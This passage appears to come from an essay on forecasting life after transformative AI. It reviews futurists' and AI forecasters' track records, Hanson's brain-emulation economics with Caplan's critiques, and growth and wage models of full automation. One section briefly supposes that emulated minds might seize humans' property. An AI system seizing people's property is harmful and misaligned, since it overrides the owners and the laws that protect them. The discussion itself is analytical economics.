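| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
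| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers' predictions were less accurate when they involved society. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the two kinds of prediction may have differed in difficulty, but the pattern is relevant to forecasting life after transformative AI. Based on impressions rather than a systematic count, *Futurism's Track Record* similarly describes futurists as fairly good at judging what will become feasible, often too early with their dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

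Arb left ambiguous predictions out of these percentages. Counting them as wrong would lower Asimov's 44% to 35%, and counting them as right would raise it to 56%. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

Karnofsky admits there is no clear standard for a good hit rate. Getting half right is impressive if the predictions were surprising, as he thinks many of Asimov's were. In 1964, for instance, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected cars to hover a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got only one of his 17 clear-cut, difficult predictions right.

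In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu started instead from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that their record is quite bad, according to the summary in *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Part of the argument is about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. About half of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky rates this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky's larger argument requires only that futurists aren't hopeless, which is a much weaker claim than that they are reliable enough to plan around.

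Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for long-range forecasts to learn from, but mostly gave up on scoring them. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". That phrase could be read to include chess computers, or to exclude everything built by 2000. He thinks a vague forecast can be judged only if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

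Muehlhauser also points out that a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecaster was. Someone who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. There is also usually no simple rule, such as extending the current trend, to compare the forecasts with. He concludes that past exercises can't show whether long-range forecasting works, not that it fails.

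Counting hits also leaves out the developments that nobody predicted. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) revisited a forecasting exercise on medical devices after five years and found both technologies that experts had wrongly expected and technologies they had missed. They attribute these errors to cognitive and motivational biases, particularly the experts' difficulty in thinking abstractly about what a device is for. Their abstract gives no hit rate and no rule for handling vague predictions, so the study is more useful for explaining errors than for estimating how common they are.

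### The record on AI

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its predictions for the first three years. Of the 35 predictions graded, 19 were fully correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. One of nine was wrong for 2022, one of ten for 2023 and five of 16 for 2024. That is still a good record for a story written before ChatGPT existed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors writes that the story could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of those years.

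*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for that year and found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). That figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, though Kokotajlo and Lifland consider both worse indicators. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027.

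Part of the shortfall may come from a changed starting point. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, when the scenario was written. The project suggested that this arguably made the grading too harsh.

Other scorecards are mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Three of the essay's major predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was more about competition between companies and countries than about what AI could do. The State of AI Report, an annual review that predicts the next twelve months, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit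 for partial hits.

Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, the opposite mistake to *AI 2027*. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. By July 2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. On three other tests of AI, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual results chances of between 7% and 20%, and experts between 21% and 44%.

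Those four surprises aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models would probably get all of them wrong. The panel was too optimistic about some other technologies. It expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended current trends.

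Other evidence also suggests that people have underestimated AI. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This change doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong, but it is consistent with the tournament results. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had been 80% confident that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, but found in August that it apparently already could.

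Moving every AI forecast earlier would have made the tournament panel's forecasts more accurate but *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 less accurate, so no single correction fixes these errors. People who write detailed scenarios of rapid progress are likely to expect it, so they may well err in a different direction from a general panel.

### What carries over past the threshold

None of these records directly tests a forecast of society after transformative AI, because nobody has seen such a society. Tetlock's forecasters answered questions about borders in a world that still consisted of nation-states, and Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein wrote about an industrial economy that stayed industrial. Almost all the AI forecasts with known outcomes are about what models can do or the companies that make them. Sarma and colleagues complain that even forecasts of when AGI will arrive lack a stock of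 resolved cases to calibrate against. We can't use the 76% score of predictions about guided missiles to judge a forecast that most households will live on a public dividend.

A good track record could mislead. In Tetlock's 1997 survey, proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, on average, and the other respondents gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. People who expect little to happen score well in quiet decades. A rule that always predicts no change could beat most experts for years and then fail on almost everything when transformative AI arrives.

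We also can't easily judge whom to trust about the distant future by who forecasts the near future well. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more when further questions resolve in 2030.

Averaging several people's forecasts is still worthwhile. The median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and in Tetlock's data averaging helped most at 25 years. Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors remain, so if all the forecasters underestimate AI, their average will too.

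Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-specialists did, but they were no better at forecasting border changes. They understood what a country needed to build a bomb and what might stop it, and they had no similar principles for borders. This difference is probably the most useful result for forecasting societies after transformative AI. A forecaster who knows what it costs to run a machine worker, and what would have to happen before wages fell to that cost, may have a similar advantage, though probably not in predicting which party will tax the machines' owners.

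## Applying existing science to an assumed technology

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The model, called an em (short for brain emulation), behaves as the scanned person would. Hanson then uses existing science to try to work out how a society of ems would live, including its wages and plumbing.

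He thought two groups had left this work undone. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, he complains that writers of realistic science fiction often combine sound physics with laughable economics. Economists understand economics better, but when they look more than a few years ahead, they ignore specific technologies and assume the economy will keep working much as it does now.

### The procedure

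1. Assume one disruptive technology. Hanson assumes that cheap ems arrive within about a century, before anyone can write software that matches a person. Their owners can copy them, pause them and change their speed, but can't do much to alter how they think.
2. Hold everything else at the academic consensus. Apart from asking an unusual question, Hanson tries not to be creative or contrarian.
3. Begin with the sciences that have the firmest theory. Physics and electrical engineering come first, then economics and business, then sociology and psychology.
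4. Take the simplest case as a baseline. Hanson assumes strong competition, little regulation, and an em economy that has already settled down, because the transition would be harder to analyse.
5. Say what will happen before saying what should.

When people do something today that theory doesn't fully explain, Hanson assumes that ems will do it too. For example, he told Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that people swear now, so ems will probably swear.

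The book is therefore a conditional forecast built on a baseline. Hanson expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes these figures in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Nobody could check them without first agreeing on what counts as a situation and what counts as useful. Hanson gave John Horgan a better defence of the exercise in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He argued that if the future deserves a hundred books, any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one, and that betting markets could estimate which technologies are likely.

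### From running cost to wages

Suppose, using invented figures, that an em lawyer costs $5 to run for each hour she experiences, and an hour of contract work sells for $100. Anyone who pays for another copy of her gets $100 of work for $5, so people keep making copies. But clients pay for their most valuable contracts first, so each further hour of legal work is worth a little less. Copying is still profitable when an extra hour is worth $40, but it stops at $5, when a new copy would only cover its running cost. Since the copies are interchangeable, none can charge more than the last one, and the wage of every such lawyer ends up near $5 an hour.

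Demand affects the number of copies but not the final wage. Let *N* be the amount of legal work done, as a multiple of the starting amount. If an extra hour of work is worth 100/√*N* dollars, its value falls to $5 when *N* reaches 400, but if it is worth 100/*N* dollars, its value falls to $5 when *N* reaches 20.

Hanson first made this argument about a contract lawyer in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before the book. His lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on the wage it could earn, even if it starts in debt for its hardware. The argument assumes that the law permits copying, that someone will lend the money, and that at least a few lawyers are willing to live on very little. A few are enough because they can keep copying themselves until they fill the market, even if everyone else dislikes the idea.

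Factories must also be able to build computers quickly. If they can't, ems will compete for scarce machines and push the running cost above $5. There also has to be real competition. Hanson notes that all the copies of one lawyer might agree to limit their numbers and could then hold the price at, say, $50.

He later gave a fuller formula in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. An em's wage equals the cost of its hardware, plus the cost of training an em divided by the number of trained copies, plus any extra needed to get a second good em to compete for that type of job. Suppose training costs $1 million and each copy works 10,000 hours. Training then adds ten cents to the hourly wage if there are a thousand copies, and $100 if there is only one. So wages approach the hardware cost in common jobs, and may stay far above it in rare ones.

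### Population, cities and working hours

The number of ems depends on how fast factories can make computers and everything that supports them. Hanson points out that a machine shop today takes about one to three months to make machines as valuable as the ones it contains. He also cites a 3D printer that could print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. For the rest of the book, he assumes the economy doubles every month. At that rate, a million ems would become about four billion in a year.

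This step assumes that nothing essential grows more slowly. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, does not find that credible. He writes on Econlib (2016) that zoning laws alone could prevent such growth, as could shortages of land or raw materials. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation might remove the obstacles to dominate the world. Caplan answered in a later Econlib post (2016) that monthly doubling means overcoming bottlenecks at an ever faster rate, and that even if ems existed, he would put the odds of such doubling at one in a million.

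Caplan's odds seem too confident, but he is right about where the argument is weak. If one component needs a metal whose mines take three years to open, fast printers won't help once the existing stock of metal runs out. Energy is a less obvious limit. Steve Fuller, a sociologist who reviewed the book, thought ems would need too much energy, but Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Fuller on Age of Em* that an em would use much less than a human brain at the same mental speed. The wage argument needs computers to become plentiful eventually, but it doesn't need monthly doubling.

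Hanson's argument about cities starts with how fast ems run. He expects that running an em twice as fast will cost about twice as much, so an hour of its experience costs the same $5 across a wide range of speeds. He also guesses that minds become inflexible after a few centuries of use, and that a career should fit within one doubling of the economy. He concludes that a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human and completes a century-long career in about five weeks.

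At that speed, a light signal to a colleague 3,000 kilometres away seems to take ten seconds each way, which makes conversation impossible, while a colleague 30 kilometres away can answer within a fifth of a second. Hanson concludes that ems would crowd into a few dense, hot cities, with pipes for cooling and transport taking up about half the space.

Caplan doubted this too, because telecommuting has done little to change cities and virtual beings have few social reasons to live close together. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that virtual meetings would be almost perfect substitutes for real ones over short distances, but that fast ems would notice the delay over longer distances. About a fifth of ems might also do physical work. The point about delay is sound physics, but how much the delay matters depends on the ems' speed, and that depends partly on the growth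 rate. If the economy took ten years to double, an em could fit a century-long career into that time by running only ten times faster than a human. A colleague 3,000 kilometres away would then seem a tenth of a second away, and ems would have much less reason to crowd together, unless they ran fast for another reason.

Hanson's forecast of working hours depends on more assumptions. An em who works for eight hours and rests for 16 costs $120 a day to run, or $15 for each hour of work. A rested em could instead make a copy that works for eight hours and then ends, at $5 an hour. Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies like this, which he calls "spurs". The arrangement works only if the job doesn't require remembering the previous day, the law doesn't treat ending a copy as murder, and ems themselves don't mind. Hanson thinks many would see ending a copy as a choice about what to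 remember. Those who objected could retire the copy and run it at a thousandth of human speed, for half a cent an hour.

Even a short-lived copy gets tired. Hanson cites research in which mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest, so about a tenth of the working day should go on breaks. These breaks would raise the cost of an hour's work from $5 to about $5.50. The argument started from the price of hardware and now also relies on measurements of human fatigue.

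### Whom firms would copy

In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argues that the whole analysis depends on which people become ems, and that there is "no simple standard academic theory of that". He thinks firms would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little private life, and treat the copies as slaves. In his view, that would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong.

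Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did so, using the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80%. Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages because Caplan had misread them, declined to judge them or disputed only their wording. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of those disagreements came from a single assumption, that ems would be like robots, and without them he would have rejected only about 31%. These figures measure one critic's agreement with the book rather than its accuracy, and Caplan chose the passages himself.

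The economists Hanson and Caplan both expect competition to favour the most productive combination of people, training and working habits. Hanson had read widely in the research on productivity and found nothing to suggest that robot-like workers, or tortured slaves, do best in modern jobs. The most productive people he knows aren't like that. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit, so an employer who hurts them loses them. Stalin's nuclear scientists, he argued, couldn't leave, feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

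Hanson thinks fear is useful mainly for routine physical work. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that the first scans would destroy the original brain. The scanners would therefore be killing the first people scanned, unless those people had volunteered because they expected decent treatment as ems.

Research on free workers can't show how best to manage workers who can't leave, so Caplan has found a gap. But one weapons project is weak evidence for his own view, and volunteers would have some power to set terms. The academic consensus doesn't answer this question, so Hanson has to use his judgment.

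The wage argument holds whether ems are free or enslaved. A free em earns about $5 an hour and spends it on staying in existence, while the owner of an enslaved em rents it out for about the same amount and covers the same expenses. Hanson told io9 that slavery therefore brings little profit when wages are near subsistence.

Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book, but it matters a great deal for the remaining humans. He expects them to lose their jobs and live comfortably on their investments, and hopes that ems will respect their property because ems depend on the same laws. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing that property. About a hundred generations might pass in one human year, so the chance would be roughly 40% a year. Hanson answered that he had offered only a reasonable hope. If firms choose docile people to copy, as Caplan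 expects, the danger largely disappears. Whether humans keep their wealth therefore depends on how docile ems would be, which neither economist can settle from the literature.

### Whether ems would stay human

Alexander admired the book but thought its ems were too much like people. Employers could give them the equivalent of stimulant drugs without the bodily side effects, suppress their interest in sex, or control the parts of their brains that produce pleasure. If an em began to think about philosophy at work, its employer would increase the dose. He expects ems would eventually have so little inner life that their human origins would hardly matter.

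In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make even keen workers more productive. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and those who build good relationships at work often do better than those who focus only on the task. A competitive firm would therefore want to keep these traits.

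This argument is persuasive about the first ems. But Hanson assumed from the start that nobody could modify ems much, and Alexander gives a good reason to doubt that. Researchers could make thousands of copies of the same mind, test a different change on each, and use backups to restore any that went wrong. If one change raised output by 5%, firms could apply it to every copy. The ability to copy minds, which Hanson needs for his argument about wages, would make it much easier to learn how to alter them. In Hanson's scenario, ems also have thousands of subjective years for such experiments.

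Alexander also noticed that Hanson often expects competition to produce the best institutions, and then predicts institutions that he has long recommended, such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. These may well be good institutions, but competition doesn't always produce what looks efficient to a forecaster. In 1900, for example, the engineer John Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q. Hanson cites Watkins as a successful forecaster, but Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat right. So an author's wishes can influence a baseline scenario even when he is careful to describe the future before judging it.

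### How errors build up

Readers also complained that the book was far too detailed. Alexander mentions two pages on swearing. Hanson told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach another conclusion, so readers can reject any of them and keep most of the rest. That is a fair defence of the passage on swearing, which supports nothing else, but it works less well for some of the larger claims.

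Hanson predicts, for example, that ems will return to the more conservative values of farming societies. This follows only if wages fall to subsistence and poverty makes people more traditional. Poverty must also have this effect on workers who never go hungry and spend their leisure in virtual luxury, and on the unusual people whom firms chose to copy. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 41% chance of being right.

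The evidence for the effect of poverty also comes largely from comparing rich and poor countries today, whose people have bodies, parents and usually children. "Consensus" here means that researchers agree about the humans they have studied, most of whom lived in industrial societies. Starting with physics helps, because the speed of light is the same for ems as for humans, but Hanson's forecasts about family life and religion rely on evidence about people whose lives are very unlike an em's.

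In a mostly welcoming review, *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* (2016), the political scientist Paul Musgrave observes that all our evidence about human societies comes from the past, so theorising about the future can look like medieval scholasticism or like playing tennis without a net. He still thinks scholars should do much more of it, though he finds the book's details open to plenty of debate.

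### From ems to trained models

AI has since advanced by a different route, which gives the method a kind of test. Hanson expected ems to come first because AI seemed so far off. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total.

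Alexander objected that Hanson was trusting informal conversations over surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within fifty years. Hanson had not asked neuroscientists when ems would arrive. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Age of Em* (2016), likewise found that the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book were those implying that human-level intelligence is hard to understand. Engineers have since trained very capable models without understanding human intelligence in much detail, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

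Some of the book's conclusions could still hold if that assumption is wrong, because they require only cheap labour that people can copy. Others depend on the workers having human minds.

| Conclusion about ems | What it needs | If the workers are trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy | Cheap copying, plentiful hardware, competing suppliers | Holds for the price of any work that models can do |
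| One expensive training serves a huge number of workers | Copying | Holds |
| Most humans must live on assets or transfers | Machines that replace people in nearly all jobs | Holds if models become that capable |
| The economy doubles every month | Copyable labour, and factories that can reproduce themselves quickly | Faces the same doubts about bottlenecks |
| Workers crowd into a few dense cities | Fast minds whose work depends on conversation | Holds in part: fast models that work together face the same delays, but many tasks need no conversation |
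| Workers take breaks, and many copies end after a day's work | Human fatigue | Fails |
| Copies form clans, fall in love, retire and hold conservative values | Human psychology | Needs a separate argument |

Models trained on human writing may pick up some human habits. But a model that writes convincingly about being tired doesn't slow down after an hour of work, so research on rest breaks doesn't apply to it.

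In a short summary on Econlib (2016), Caplan predicts that ems would differ only modestly from other AI systems, because firms would copy robot-like people, and he calls discussion of ems' love lives silly. If he is right, the conclusions that depend on ordinary human psychology fail even in a world of ems. The argument about wages holds either way, so it is the best candidate for a result that doesn't depend on which technology arrives.

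The argument needs fewer assumptions when applied to trained models, since nobody has to find people who will agree to live in poverty as copies of themselves. Hanson's formula still applies, so a model that costs $1 billion to train and does 500 million hours of work has to earn $2 an hour on top of its running cost to recover the cost of training. The assumption of competition may be weaker, because if training is so expensive that only one firm can afford it, that firm could charge just under the human wage and keep the difference.

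A human who does the same work as a machine can't charge much more than the machine's price, which may be far too little to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the supply of labour grows much faster than the supply of physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, each extra worker adds less to output, and human wages could crash.

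Both arguments require machines that can replace people, and the em scenario assumes such machines. A good emulation of a lawyer can do everything the lawyer does at a desk, from drafting a contract to calming an angry client. Trained models have much less even abilities. As long as they can draft the contract but not calm the client, a human lawyer who uses them may become more productive and earn more. In a 1998 growth model described in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson found that wages could rise while machines did only some jobs and fall once they did most. For trained models, then, the wage argument applies task by task, and a lawyer's income depends on which tasks still need a person and how much clients will pay for them.

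## Economic models of full automation

Economists have built formal models of how wages depend on the tasks that machines still can't do. They treat production as a long list of tasks, assume that machines take over a growing share of them, and calculate conditional forecasts for output, wages and the owners of machines.

### Why machines have usually raised wages

Production currently needs both workers and machines. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) points out that a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. Economists use "capital" to mean hammers, factories, computers and everything else productive that isn't labour. As capital accumulates, each extra unit earns its owner less, while workers become more valuable because each has more equipment to use.

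Automation can break this pattern by letting capital do work that people did. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume that a unit of labour can do any task and that a unit of capital can do any automated task equally well. Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can make up for less of one task with more of another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one task limits total output.

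Let *K* be the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour, *A* general productivity and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. With σ = 0.5, Korinek and Suh's formula for output simplifies to *Y* = *A* / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*], as long as workers are scarce. The table shows output for *A* = 1, *L* = 1 and *K* = 10.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
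| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first, as in Hanson's 1998 growth model, because plentiful machines do the automated tasks and workers concentrate on the rest. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, displaced workers crowd into so few tasks that wages fall. From 91%, some workers have to do the same tasks as machines, and every worker earns what a unit of capital earns.

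The table assumes a fixed amount of capital, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it and wages recover somewhat. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of tasks still needs people. Wages collapse, then start rising again after about nine years, once there is enough new capital to make workers scarce.

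### When machines can do every task

With full automation, a worker adds no more to output than a unit of capital does, and the formula becomes *Y* = *A*(*K* + *L*). Labour's share of income is then *L*/(*K* + *L*), which tends to zero as capital accumulates. The share is 9% with ten units of capital per worker and 0.1% with a thousand.

*A* is now also the yearly output of one unit of capital. Suppose society invests a share *s* of its output, and a share *d* of all capital wears out each year. Capital then changes by *sA*(*K* + *L*) − *dK* a year. Dividing by *K* gives its growth rate, *sA*(1 + *L*/*K*) − *d*. As capital outgrows labour, *L*/*K* shrinks towards zero, and the growth rates of both capital and output approach *sA* − *d*.

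With *s* = 0.3 and *d* = 5%, growth depends on how long capital takes to produce its own value. If it takes three years, *A* is 1/3 and the economy grows by 5% a year, so full automation is compatible with quite ordinary growth. If it takes only one year, *A* is 1 and growth is 25%, which doubles output about every three years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from an economy like today's, which invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital. Its capital grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%, a year. If people doubled the share of output they invest, capital would at first grow by 11% a year. But without enough workers to use them, new machines would add less and less output, and growth would fall back to 3%. Full automation would remove the need for workers, so growth could stay at 11%.

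In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year, compared with about 2% in their business-as-usual scenario. They set annual output per unit of capital at 0.5 and depreciation at 10%, and let households choose how much to save. For growth to reach 18%, households must save 56% of output, since 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. The result therefore depends on a high saving rate as well as on capable AI, and growth would be only 5% if households saved 30%.

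### Whether workers end up poorer

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the wage falls from about 1.40, the level implied by their starting values, to 0.50 under full automation and stays there however rich the economy becomes. A falling wage is different from a falling share of a growing economy, which a worker can experience even while the wage rises.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic result. As in the argument about ems, wages are tied to the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker, but workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. To show this, Restrepo imagines a few workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. A competitive economy is already efficient, so this move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore already be earning at least what they would produce there.

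The two results differ because workers who leave would need to take capital with them only in Korinek and Suh's model. Labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs in Restrepo's model, so workers can leave with just their own labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker initially uses 4.6 units of capital to produce about 2.14 units of output, and pays about 0.16 to rent each unit of capital. After full automation, each unit of capital can earn 0.50 elsewhere, so renting the same equipment would cost 2.30, more than the worker could produce with it.

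Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if workers must compete with the AI economy for other finite resources, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. That seems more plausible for energy than for land. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input such as minerals to their model, growth eventually stops, and wages fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always need people.

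Labour's share could also take a long time to vanish. Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people.

### One task that still needs a person

Suppose a house takes 95 hours of work that machines can do and five hours that only a human electrician can do. If the machines become free and instant and everyone retrains as an electrician, the economy can build 20 times as many houses, because each now needs five human hours instead of 100. After that, output per person grows only as fast as electricians improve. Buyers pay nothing for machine time, so all the income goes to electricians and labour's share is 100%, whereas with full automation it tended to zero.

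Most products allow more substitution between tasks than this house does. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if tasks that now account for a share *c* of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − *c*)]^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. For all the work that people do at a computer, they take *c* to be a third. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by 238% if σ is 0.75. If σ were 1, the gain would be infinite.

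The calculation assumes that the displaced programmers and lawyers stay idle. If they became nurses and builders, output would rise further. It is also hard to choose σ from past data. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour in the US economy. But those estimates are based on machines that couldn't do most of a worker's job. They also measure substitution between capital and labour, while Jones and Tonetti need a value for substitution between tasks.

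A task that only humans can do doesn't necessarily hold back growth. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as live performance, which need not. Trammell and Patel likewise think that full automation requires only that people accept machine-made alternatives well enough not to shift their spending rapidly to the human version. Fans wouldn't have to love a robot athlete as much as a human one. Whether nursing is a bottleneck would then depend partly on how much patients would give up to have a human nurse.

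Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when automation speeds up research as well as production. In the slow version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

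These rates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate how automated each task was in past years. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow simulation therefore has weaker historical support than it appears to have.

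The fast simulation now projects faster growth than before, reaching 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which argues for at least 30% because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak-link bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously.

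### Forecasts from 0.1% to 30%

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Much of this range comes from different assumptions about what AI will do. The European Central Bank's estimate of 0.29%, for example, assumes that only 5% of jobs are at high risk of automation (Cunningham, 2025). The 30% estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose model ends with machines doing everything.

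In the *GATE* model (2025), investment buys computing power and research, which allow AI to do more tasks. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but growth is still very fast because AI gradually turns labour into something people can accumulate, like capital. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

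*GATE* calculates the choices of an imaginary planner who wants to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the standard version, knows exactly how much computing power full automation requires. Its results are therefore not really a forecast of what firms and governments will do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. The potential gains are enormous because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. But real investors don't know when AI could do all that work, and they might not capture the gains if it did.

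The default settings also assume that software can replace people at every task without extra equipment. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that robots would probably be necessary, and that leaving them out leads to some unrealistic predictions. On the other hand, the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and that progress would make growth faster.

A RAND simulation compares an economy in which AI remains a tool with one in which it can fully replace workers. The second grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average (median 2.6). RAND presents this as an upper bound on the economic gains, because the simulation assumes that the AI systems are safe and do what people want. The difference is still far smaller than the 16-point gap between Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

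### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, the distribution of income depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel start from the current distribution of wealth in the United States, where the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer households often hold their wealth in their homes, which don't contribute to building robots.

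The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution. One estimate is that it might settle around 0.95 after full automation if everyone faced the same taxes, saved the same proportion and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

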